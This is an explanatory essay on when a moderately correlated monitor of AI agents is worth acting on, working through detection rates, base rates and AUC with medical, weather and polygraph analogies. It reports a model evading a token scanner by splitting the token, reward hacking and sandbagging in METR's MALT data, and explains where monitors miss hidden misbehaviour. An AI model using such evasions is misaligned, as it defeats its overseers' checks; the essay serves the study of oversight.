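# When a moderately correlated safety proxy is good enough to act on

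## What a safety proxy is and how an alarm can be right or wrong

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, sometimes for days. Companies that run agents often also run a monitor, a second system that scores what the agent does and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. Suppose the monitor flags an agent that has spent the afternoon repairing a company's payment software. The engineer on duty can ignore the alarm, read the log to see what the agent did, or stop the agent. Ignoring the alarm does no harm if the agent was doing honest work, but could lose the company a lot of money if it was adding a back door to the software. Stopping the agent wastes an afternoon's work if the alarm was false. Reading the log takes an hour and may not show whether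 the alarm was right.

The engineer cannot see whether the agent is misbehaving, so they use the monitor's score instead. The score is a safety proxy, a measurable signal that people use in place of a safety-relevant fact they cannot observe directly. The decision is difficult when the proxy is neither perfect nor worthless. Its scores then tend to be higher when something is wrong, but they are often high when nothing is wrong and low when something is.

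### Why anyone needs a proxy

Intent is not directly observable. An agent that deletes a folder of test results may be tidying up or destroying evidence that its code fails, and the command is the same either way. Harm can be hidden too, because a deliberately planted security hole looks like an ordinary bug and does nothing until somebody uses it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use. A model was assigned a problem, noticed that other systems had already submitted successful but private solutions, and tried to get them from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them only when the program ran, so that the complete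 token never appeared in one piece. Splitting a string is ordinary programming, and its purpose here is clear only from the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI afterwards added a monitor that follows entire sessions and can pause one for the user to examine.

Sometimes the fact could be observed, but doing so is impractical. Medicine has many proxies for such facts. In radiotherapy for cancer of the left breast, the dose that reaches a coronary artery depends on whether the patient lies on her back or her front, and the better position differs from patient to patient. A clinic can find out by scanning the patient and planning the treatment in both positions, but that takes money and staff time and exposes her to extra radiation. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, therefore predicted the better position from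 body mass index and two measurements of where the heart lies. Similarly, an AI company could have experts review every line of every agent session, but then there would be little point in using the agent.

Rárosi and colleagues caution that even the full procedure is only a "gold standard", the closest available approximation to the truth, which people have to treat as the truth because they have nothing better. The same caution applies when a developer reports that a monitor catches some share of misbehaviour. "Misbehaviour" here usually means sessions that human reviewers labelled that way, or sessions in which researchers told a model to misbehave. The reported share doesn't account for any misbehaviour the reviewers missed.

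Most monitors for AI agents fall into a few kinds, which differ in what they look at:

- An action monitor is a second language model that reads what the agent did (its commands, file edits and messages) and rates how suspicious it looks.
- A reasoning monitor is a second language model that reads the agent's chain of thought, the working notes in plain words that many models write before they act.
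- A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that works on the agent's internal activity, meaning the numbers inside the network while it runs.

The split token would have been easy to detect with a reasoning monitor, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. It would have been much harder to detect with a monitor that saw only single commands. But every kind of monitor produces a number, and the same calculations apply to the alarms from all of them.

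### The four outcomes of an alarm

The example monitor is an invented monitor that its developers test on 2,000 past sessions. They know that the agent misbehaved in 1,000 of these sessions and did nothing wrong in the other 1,000. A test set split evenly like this is called balanced. The monitor's scores on these sessions have a correlation of 0.5 with whether the agent misbehaved, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The developers set the monitor to raise an alarm on 5% of the harmless sessions and count the results.

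| | Agent misbehaved | Nothing was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 310 (correct alarms) | 50 (false alarms) | 360 |
| No alarm | 690 (misses) | 950 (correctly left alone) | 1,640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Every basic measure of a monitor comes out of these cells.

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing sought is really present. Here it is 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%, but only because the developers built the test set that way. In actual use the agent misbehaves in about 1 session in 1,000.
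- The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm: 310 of 1,000, or 31%. Doctors call it sensitivity and machine-learning researchers call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- The predictive value is the share of alarms that are real cases: 310 of 360, or 86%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more common an alarm is among real cases than among harmless ones: 31% divided by 5%, or 6.2.

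People often mix these up, most commonly by taking "a 5% false positive rate" to mean that 5% of the alarms are false. In the table, 50 of the 360 alarms are false, which is 14%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raised an alarm, so you calculate it down a column. An engineer who sees an alarm wants to know whether anything was wrong, so she needs the top row, which counts only the sessions that raised an alarm.

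The odds that an alarm is real equal the base rate, written as the odds of real cases to harmless ones, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. On the balanced test set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and an alarm raises them to 6.2 to 1, which matches the 310 real alarms and 50 false ones. The likelihood ratio stays the same when the base rate changes, provided that the monitor's two error rates also stay the same.

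An alarm from the example monitor is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is. Of the 1,640 sessions without an alarm, 690 (42%) were real cases, compared with 50% of all sessions.

### How a score becomes an alarm

Nothing in the monitor itself fixes the 31% or the 5%. The monitor produces a score, and somebody picks a cut-off, or threshold, above which the score counts as an alarm. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write the rule in one line. With s(x) for the score of case x and τ for the cut-off:

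alarm if s(x) ≥ τ, no alarm if s(x) < τ

Raising the cut-off τ removes false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose the example monitor's scores follow a bell curve among the real cases and another of the same width, centred lower, among the harmless ones. If the developers raise the cut-off until only 1% of harmless sessions set off the alarm, the detection rate drops from 31% to about 12%. If they lower it until the monitor catches 62% of the real cases, the false positive rate climbs to 20%. At the extremes, a very low cut-off flags every session and misses nothing, while a very high one flags no sessions and so catches nothing. Because the two curves overlap, eliminating both kinds of error would take a better score, not just a different cut-off.

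The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting a monitor's detection rate against its false positive rate for every possible cut-off. A monitor that scored sessions at random would give a straight diagonal line, where catching 30% of the real cases means marking 30% of the harmless ones too. A perfect monitor's curve would reach the top left corner, where every real case is caught with no false alarms. The example monitor's curve bows upwards between the diagonal and that corner.

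Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. The example monitor has an AUC of about 0.79. The AUC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it averages over cut-offs that nobody would use, and two monitors with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the cut-off in use.

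*Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) treats the ROC curve as a summary of the information in a score, without assuming a particular cut-off, and recommends it when many users with different losses will rely on the same forecast. A bank and a hobbyist could buy the same monitor and sensibly run it at different cut-offs, because missed cases and false alarms harm them to different degrees.

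### Accurate and worth acting on

Whether a proxy is accurate and whether anyone should act on it are different questions, as a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 shows. In July of that year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pooled the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes came without a forecast. The other 2,680 times, he forecast no tornado and none came. Overall, 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, even though most of his tornado forecasts were wrong.

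It took about a month for somebody to object. "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season", wrote a correspondent to *Science* who signed as "G", and still be right at least 95% of the time. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that "G" was G. K. Gilbert, who made the same point under his own name in September: a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2% on Finley's data and beaten him. Such a forecaster would also have been no use to anyone. (The measures still trip people up. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, gives odds of 45 to 1 that one of Finley's tornado forecasts would be a hit, when 28 were hits and 72 were not. The 45 is a different quantity, the odds of a tornado after a forecast of one divided by the odds after a forecast of none.)

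That November, the philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce published a short paper that contained two measures. The first, which he called the "science of the method", is a better measure of accuracy, though it still measures only accuracy. It is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Finley caught 55% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the occasions without a tornado, so he scores 0.52, while the forecaster who always says "no" scores zero.

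Peirce's second measure, the "utility of the method", brings in what the forecasts are for. Give each correct warning a profit p and each false one a loss l, and take the average over all N forecasts:

utility = (p × correct warnings − l × false warnings) / N

If a correct warning does as much good as a false one does harm, Finley's season comes to 28 − 72, a loss of 44 units, and the district would have done better to ignore him. If a correct warning does ten times as much good, because people get into their cellars in time, the season comes to 280 − 72, a gain of 208. Finley's forecasts and every measure of their accuracy are the same in both cases. Murphy thinks this may have been the first analysis of the economic value of weather forecasts.

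Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was still the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability. Accuracy gives every error the same weight. In the example of the engineer and the payment software, it would count a missed back door as exactly as bad as a false alarm that interrupts the engineer's afternoon.

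Peirce's first measure can mislead in the same way when somebody uses it to pick a cut-off. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, built a model to predict death from coronary disease within 30 years, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. They set the model's cut-off at the point that maximised the detection rate minus the false positive rate, then assessed how much it would help doctors who weigh needless treatment against missed disease in different ways. It helped doctors whose weights were close to that cut-off. As the weights moved away from it, the model soon did worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

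## What a given correlation means in detections and false alarms

The example monitor's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with misbehaviour. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of that size large, yet the monitor catches only 31% of misbehaving sessions at a 5% false positive rate. The 31% is calculated from the correlation, assuming that the scores of misbehaving and harmless sessions follow bell curves of equal width.

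### From a correlation to error rates

Let the scores of the harmless sessions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of the scores lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The scores of the real cases then form the same curve, shifted upwards by a distance d' (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance is the separation, and the error rates follow from it.

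The formulas also use Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ(0) = 0.5, and 95% lies below 1.645, so Φ(1.645) = 0.95.

To raise an alarm on 5% of the harmless sessions, the developers therefore have to put the cut-off at 1.645. The real cases average d', so the share of them above the cut-off is:

detection rate at a 5% false positive rate = Φ(d' − 1.645)

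For a 1% false positive rate the cut-off moves to 2.326, and for 0.1% it moves to 3.090.

For the AUC, take one real case and one harmless one at random. The difference between their scores averages d'. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances (the squared standard deviations) add up, and 1 + 1 = 2. The real case scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, which gives:

AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

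The correlation, r, depends on one more quantity: p, the base rate in the set of sessions on which somebody measured it. The square of r is the share of all the variance in the scores that comes from the gap between the two groups. The gap contributes p(1 − p)d'² and the spread within the groups contributes 1. Dividing the gap's part by the total and taking the square root gives:

r = d' / √(d'² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

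*Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) gives these conversions between r, d' and the AUC, and tabulates them for 500 AUC values.

On the example monitor's balanced test set, p is 0.5 and 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4. Solving for the separation gives d' = 2r/√(1 − r²), which for r = 0.5 is 1.15. The AUC is then Φ(0.82), or 0.79, and the detection rate is Φ(−0.49), or 31%. Other correlations work the same way:

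| Correlation on a balanced test set | Separation (d') | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 31% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 0.92 | 62% | 36% |
| 0.78 | 2.49 | 0.96 | 80% | 57% |

The detection rate is not proportional to the correlation, and small gains at high correlations improve it substantially. At a 5% false positive rate, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 doubles the detection rate, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.78 adds another 18 percentage points.

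The AUC is also easy to misread. An AUC of 0.79 means the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad session above a randomly chosen good one 79% of the time. It doesn't mean the monitor is right about 79% of sessions, because the engineer doesn't receive them in pairs known to contain exactly one bad session.

### The same monitor at a different base rate

Suppose the developers now measure the correlation in actual use, where the agent misbehaves in 1 session in 1,000. The monitor and the separation are the same, but 1/(p(1 − p)) rises from 4 to about 1,001, so the correlation drops to 1.15/√(1.33 + 1,001), or about 0.04.

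The monitor's AUC and detection rate are unchanged. The correlation falls because real cases are now so scarce that nearly all the variation in scores is among harmless sessions. The same monitor would have a correlation of 0.33 at a base rate of 10% and 0.11 at 1%.

If a correlation of 0.5 were instead measured in actual use, with 1 real case in 1,000, the separation would have to be about 18 standard deviations, and the monitor would make almost no mistakes. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore describe a monitor that misses most misbehaviour or one that is close to perfect, and readers need the base rate to tell which.

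The effect shows up clearly in real data. Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, took the records of 60,415 Canadian federal offenders and looked at 109 yes-or-no items, such as whether the person had a prior violent offence. They measured how strongly each item went with the parole officer's overall rating of risk. Two of the items make a good comparison:

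| Item | Base rate | AUC | Separation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior violent offence | 50% | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Prior offence against a disabled or infirm victim | 0.6% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The two items are about equally informative as measured by AUC, but the first item's correlation looks respectable and the second's looks worthless. The formula for r reproduces both correlations, even though a three-level risk rating is far from normally distributed. Across all 109 items, the distance of the base rate from 50% accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the correlations, so a correlation mostly reflected how common the item was.

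Some statisticians defend this behaviour. Rare events are harder to predict, in the sense that trying to predict them produces many false positives, and a shrinking correlation reflects that. Babchishin and Helmus accept the point but prefer the AUC or the separation for most comparisons. Their preference seems right for monitors, because a buyer comparing two monitors doesn't want the answer to depend on how many bad sessions each developer put in the test set. The base rate matters a great deal to what an alarm is worth, but it's better to state it separately than to leave it inside r.

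### Why a strong association can make a poor test

The same problem arose in medicine long before anyone monitored AI agents. In 1999, Wald, Hackshaw and Frost asked in the *British Medical Journal* when a risk factor for a disease can serve as a worthwhile screening test. They answered that the association has to be far stronger than most people realize. Noble and Bourret (2026) quote their answer at length in *How physiology solves the gene-centric impasse*.

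Researchers who study the causes of disease often compare the fifth of people with the highest values of a risk factor with the fifth who have the lowest. If the odds of disease are five times higher in the top fifth, the risk factor is a serious one. Wald, Hackshaw and Frost calculated how well such risk factors work as screening tests, assuming their values follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the disease. Even when the odds are 200 times higher in the top fifth, the test detects no more than about 56% of cases at a 5% false positive rate.

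The example monitor helps to explain why. If we divide its range of scores into five bands that each hold a fifth of the harmless sessions, the top band holds 62.3% of the real cases and the bottom band holds 2.3%. The odds of misbehaviour are therefore 27 times as high in the top band as in the bottom. This ratio makes the monitor look better than it is, because it leaves out the three middle bands, which hold more than a third of the real cases. To catch the 62.3%, the developers would also have to raise an alarm on every session in the top band, including a fifth of all the harmless ones.

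The same point holds without any bell curves for a marker that is either present or absent. If the odds of having the marker are three times as high among people with a disease as among people without it, the odds ratio is 3. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) calls such a marker a very poor classification tool. If 10% of healthy people have it, their odds are 1 to 9. Three times that is 1 to 3, so 25% of people with the disease have it. A marker that catches 80% of cases while flagging 5% of healthy people must have an odds ratio of 76. The example monitor's alarm has an odds ratio of about 8.5.

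This arithmetic matters for polygenic risk scores, which companies sell to consumers and policymakers have hoped to use for prevention. A polygenic risk score estimates a person's risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants, from a few hundred to a few million. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) converted the published results for 926 scores and 310 diseases into detection rates. At a 5% false positive rate, the median score detected 11% of the people who developed the disease, compared with 5% for a test that flagged people at random.

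Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, argues that the usual ways of reporting these scores hide how weak they are, and sets the typical score beside a test that detects 80% of cases, which counts as good in medical screening. The example monitor falls between them:

| | Typical polygenic score | Example monitor | Good screening test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 5% false positives | 11% | 31% | 80% |
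| Separation (d') | 0.4 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Odds ratio, top fifth against bottom fifth | 3 | 27 | 2,284 |

An odds ratio of 2,284 is so much larger than those people usually see that intuition about "strong" associations doesn't help. Intuition is also a poor guide to claims of progress. A 2023 score for coronary artery disease used data from more than 269,000 patients, and its developers reported a significant improvement over their 2018 version. By Hingorani's conversion, the detection rate rose from 11% to 14%.

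Graphs can mislead in the same way as ratios. Hingorani criticizes one that plots breast cancer by age only for the women with the highest 3% of scores, the lowest 3% and the middle 20%. It omits the other 74% of women, who had 72% of the cancers. The lines it does show are far apart, which makes the score look powerful.

The 80% standard is a convention for screening large numbers of healthy people without symptoms, and it would be a mistake to use it as a pass mark for AI monitors. The method of converting a correlation into detections and false alarms still applies to them, as does the warning that an association that looks strong may leave most real cases undetected.

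### When a modest correlation is enough

In 1939 the psychologists Taylor and Russell published a set of tables suggesting that a test that predicts job performance only modestly can still be worth using when an employer has many applicants and few vacancies.

*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* states the question in modern terms: what proportion of the people hired will succeed? The answer depends on the base rate (here the share of all applicants who would succeed), the selection ratio (the share the employer hires) and the validity (the correlation between test score and job performance). Write X for the test score and Y for performance, with x as the lowest score that gets an applicant hired and y as the lowest performance that counts as success. Then:

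share of hires who succeed = P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y) / P(X ≥ x)

where P means probability, and X and Y follow a joint bell curve with the given correlation. Suppose half of all applicants would succeed and the validity is 0.5. An employer who hires the better-scoring half of the applicants gets a success rate of 67%, against 50% for hiring at random. An employer who can afford to be choosy and hires only the top 10% gets 84%. Even with a validity of 0.3, hiring the top 10% gives 71%.

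The employer's test is weaker than the example monitor, although both have a correlation of 0.5. Taylor and Russell's correlation is between two continuous quantities, and dividing one of them into success and failure shrinks it. With an even split, Salgado's conversion reduces 0.5 to 0.4, and the separation is only 0.87. As a screening test for good applicants, it would detect about 22% of them at a 5% false positive rate. Hingorani would call that poor, yet the choosy employer has cut the share of bad hires from 50% to 16%.

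The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different uses of a test. Screening requires a decision about every person, so each affected person the test misses counts as a failure. The employer doesn't need a correct decision about every applicant, because turning away good applicants does the employer no harm as long as enough good ones remain to fill the vacancies.

A team that reviews agent sessions is sometimes in the employer's position. Suppose it has time to read 1% of them. If it picks sessions at random, it will read about 1% of the real cases. If it reads the sessions that the example monitor scores highest, it will read about 12% of the real cases. With a monitor whose balanced correlation is just 0.3, it would still read about 4%. Most of the sessions it reads will be harmless either way, but the false alarms take no extra time because the team would have read the same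 number of sessions anyway. The monitor's ranking only has to be better than the way the team would otherwise choose sessions.

This is a much lower bar than the screening standard, but the team clears it only if it has a fixed amount of attention to allocate and can accept missing the cases it doesn't reach. Reading 12% of the real cases is a good result for a team that wants examples to learn from or a rough idea of what its agents do. It's a bad result for a company that has to keep every back door out of its payment software, since 88% of the real cases went unread. If the company treats the unread sessions as cleared, it is again using the monitor to classify every case, which the monitor isn't accurate enough to do.

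It also matters whether the team needs to find the worst cases or just some real ones. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) notes that Taylor and Russell's employer wants satisfactory applicants, and that picking out the very best is a much more stringent aim. Similarly, finding the ten most dangerous sessions of the month is harder with the same scores than collecting examples, for which any real case will do.

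Random selection can also be too weak a baseline. Hingorani describes an analysis that used a polygenic score to choose which women in their forties should have breast screening before the usual age of 50. The fifth of women with the highest scores would have 37% of the cancers that arise each year in that age group (2,811 of 7,533), nearly twice the 20% expected from choosing at random. But offering screening to the oldest fifth instead, in effect from age 48, would find a similar number of cancers and prevent a similar number of deaths, without testing the DNA of four million women. A review team should likewise compare its monitor with a simple rule that needs no monitor, such as reading the longest sessions or the ones that touched the payment code.

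### Where the bell curves fail

Equal bell curves suit polygenic scores well. Each score is the sum of many small, independent effects, which typically produces a bell curve, and Hingorani and colleagues report that the spread is the same in people with and without the disease. We have no comparable reason to expect equal bell curves from a language model's suspicion ratings. Salgado warns that the equal-width assumption can fail in psychology too, sometimes because researchers tested only a selected group, such as the most violent offenders, whose scores vary less than those of the whole population. A test set containing only blatant misbehaviour could similarly reduce the spread of a monitor's scores.

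Unequal widths matter surprisingly little to the correlation and the AUC, and a great deal to the detection rate at a strict cut-off. Here are three monitors that all have a correlation of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.79 on a balanced test set. They differ only in how widely the scores of the real cases spread, compared with those of the harmless sessions:

| Spread of real cases | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.1% |
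|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as wide | 16% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Equal (example monitor) | 31% | 12% | 2.6% |
| One and a half times as wide | 45% | 28% | 14% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the best of the three monitors catches nearly three times as many real cases as the worst. At 0.1%, it catches well over a hundred times as many. At that rate, the narrow monitor flags 0.1% of harmless sessions but 0.08% of real cases, so an alarm from it is slight evidence that nothing is wrong.

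The curves may not be bell-shaped. Suppose that 30% of misbehaviour is crude and gets extremely high scores, while the other 70% is well hidden and scores exactly like honest work. The AUC is then 0.65, from which the formulas predict a detection rate of 14% at a 5% false positive rate. The actual rate is 33.5%, because the monitor catches all the crude cases and, by chance, 5% of the hidden ones. Raising the cut-off to reach a 0.1% false positive rate reduces detection only to about 30%, since the crude cases still stand out. Lowering the cut-off helps little, because no cut-off separates the hidden cases from honest work.

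Harmless sessions with high scores can also make misbehaviour hard to detect. An agent that tests a company's defences, for example, writes attack code with full permission. If 2% of harmless sessions are like this and score higher than nearly all real misbehaviour, any cut-off strict enough to bring the false positive rate below 2% will miss nearly all of it.

The formulas can therefore turn a reported correlation or AUC into a rough detection rate at a cut-off that flags about 5% of harmless sessions, and they can help spot claims that can't be as impressive as they sound. They are a poor guide at 0.1%, where a busy company may well want to run its monitor. Developers have to measure the detection rate at that cut-off directly, which takes a lot of harmless sessions because only about one in 1,000 will score above it.

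## How rare misbehaviour changes what an alarm is worth

A busy company needs a strict cut-off because nearly all of its sessions are harmless. The agent that the example monitor watches misbehaves in about 1 session in 1,000, so a million sessions contain about 1,000 real cases and 999,000 harmless ones. The monitor catches 31% of the real cases, which is 310, and raises an alarm on 5% of the harmless sessions, which is 49,950. An engineer who checks these alarms will find about 161 false ones for each real one. On the balanced test set, 86% of the same monitor's alarms were real.

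### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation. Write P(alarm | real), the probability of an alarm given a real case, for the detection rate, and P(real | alarm) for the predictive value. The probability that a session is a real case and also raises an alarm is P(real) × P(alarm | real). Dividing that by the probability of any alarm at all gives the predictive value:

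P(real | alarm) = P(real) × P(alarm | real) / P(alarm)

The same reasoning works for harmless sessions:

P(harmless | alarm) = P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless) / P(alarm)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(alarm). On the left are now the odds that an alarm is real. On the right are the odds before the alarm, P(real) / P(harmless), multiplied by the detection rate over the false positive rate, which is the likelihood ratio:

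odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

For the example monitor, the odds of misbehaviour are 1 to 999 before an alarm and the likelihood ratio is 6.2, so the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 161. An alarm makes misbehaviour about six times as likely, but misbehaviour is so rare that the session is still almost certainly harmless. The rule also works for sessions without an alarm, where the likelihood ratio is 69% divided by 95%, or 0.73, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 1,375.

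People often judge a positive result by the test's accuracy alone and ignore how common the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

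If 1 in 1,000 cases is misbehaviour, half of a monitor's alarms will be real only if it is 999 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 999). A monitor that detects 80% of real cases therefore needs a false positive rate of no more than 80%/999, or about 0.08%. Even a monitor that catches every real case can't exceed about 0.1%. If scores for real and harmless cases follow normal distributions of equal width, 80% detection at 0.08% false positives requires means 4.0 standard deviations apart. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.998 and a correlation of 0.89 between score and label on a balanced test set.

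The example monitor can't in practice reach even odds by raising its cut-off. At a 1% false positive rate, the odds that an alarm is real improve to 1 to 83. At 0.1% they improve to 1 to 38, but the monitor then catches only 2.6% of real cases. If its scores followed the bell curves even at the extremes, the odds would become even only at a cut-off that caught fewer than one real case in ten million.

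### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The closest precedent is the polygraph, which US agencies have used to look for spies among their own staff. It records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific committee's review of the evidence, considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. The hypothetical polygraph has an AUC of 0.90, which is well above the example monitor's 0.79 and higher than the committee expected of any real polygraph in the field.

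| Cut-off | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the first cut-off, investigators have to look for 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. With the second, they have only 41 suspects, but most of the spies have passed the test. The second cut-off classifies over 99.5% of the employees correctly, but as with Finley's tornado forecasts, doing nothing would score higher, because passing everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

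The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, gives the number of false alarms for each correct one under a range of assumptions. It assumes bell curves of equal width. These are the values for a cut-off that detects half of the real cases:

| Base rate | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 | 545 |
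| 1 in 100 | 7.0 | 23 | 41 | 54 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Moving from the worst test to the best divides the number of false alarms by about eight, while moving from the top row to the bottom divides it by about a thousand. The cut-off also matters, but less than the base rate. With an AUC of 0.80 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test raises 452 false alarms per spy caught if the cut-off is set to catch 80% of spies, and 104 if it is set to catch 20%. The example monitor catches 31% and raises 161, which is between the values for 20% and 50%.

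The National Research Council concludes that the base rate is by far the most important of the three factors. This is true over the range in the table, but the table stops at an AUC of 0.90, and accuracy matters much more above that. Continuing the top row with the same formulas gives about 13 false alarms per real case at an AUC of 0.96 and about 1 at 0.99, although these figures depend on the far tails of the bell curves, where the formulas are least reliable. The committee was reviewing polygraphs, so it had no reason to consider AUCs this high, but people assessing AI monitors do.

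The committee decided that polygraph screening at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories employ people with access to nuclear secrets, offered "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It judged the test too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for employee screening. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not directly to action against the employee. The committee thought screening might deter some spies, but it worried that agencies would relax their other precautions because they believed the polygraph was catching people.

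Polygraph screening probably performs worse than the tables suggest. All 57 studies behind the committee's accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the subject knew exactly what to lie about. Screening questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, are vaguer, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. The committee therefore expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening than in the studies. The studies themselves probably overestimated how well polygraphs work in real investigations.

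The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors, but the committee's conclusion may not. The committee objected partly because false alarms damage the careers of loyal staff and drive good people out of national security work, whereas an engineer who stops an AI agent by mistake loses an afternoon of the agent's work.

### Two break-ins among 100,000 events

Intrusion detection, which searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in, is closer to monitoring agents. Axelsson imagined a small office network with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and at most two attempted break-ins a day. Each attempt leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which at most two are real, so the base rate is at most 1 in 50,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with all the alarms.

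Suppose the detector catches every break-in. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it can raise a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, or about one a day. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize break-ins.

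Axelsson then compared this target with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. The detectors that flagged any unusual behaviour did worst. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, but in the largest test their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

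The target depends on what counts as one case, and Axelsson acknowledged that the choice of ten records was a simplification. Developers of AI monitors face the same choice, because a monitor can score a whole session or every action within it. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per action and a harmless session contains 200 actions, the monitor has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in that session, assuming the errors are independent. A false positive rate per action therefore can't be combined with a base rate per session until one of them is converted.

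### What AI monitors achieve

In October 2025 METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents at work, covering 403 software and research tasks and 21 models. METR built it to check monitors it was already using during its tests to look for reward hacking, where an agent cheats on a task's scoring, and sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do.

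The reward hacking examples occurred naturally. METR searched its existing runs for suspicious keywords and implausibly good scores, reviewed the candidates by hand and kept 103. It also looked for natural sandbagging but found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or otherwise underperform without getting caught. A second model then edited the transcripts to remove any mention of these instructions from the agent's reasoning. For comparison, reviewers confirmed that 1,014 other runs were harmless.

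Each monitor was a language model that read a transcript in pieces and gave it a score from 0 to 10. The first two columns below are METR's results for the best monitors, and the other two apply Bayes' rule to them:

| | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives | Likelihood ratio | Odds that an alarm is real, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% | 17 | 1 to 57 |
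| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% | 16 | 1 to 64 |

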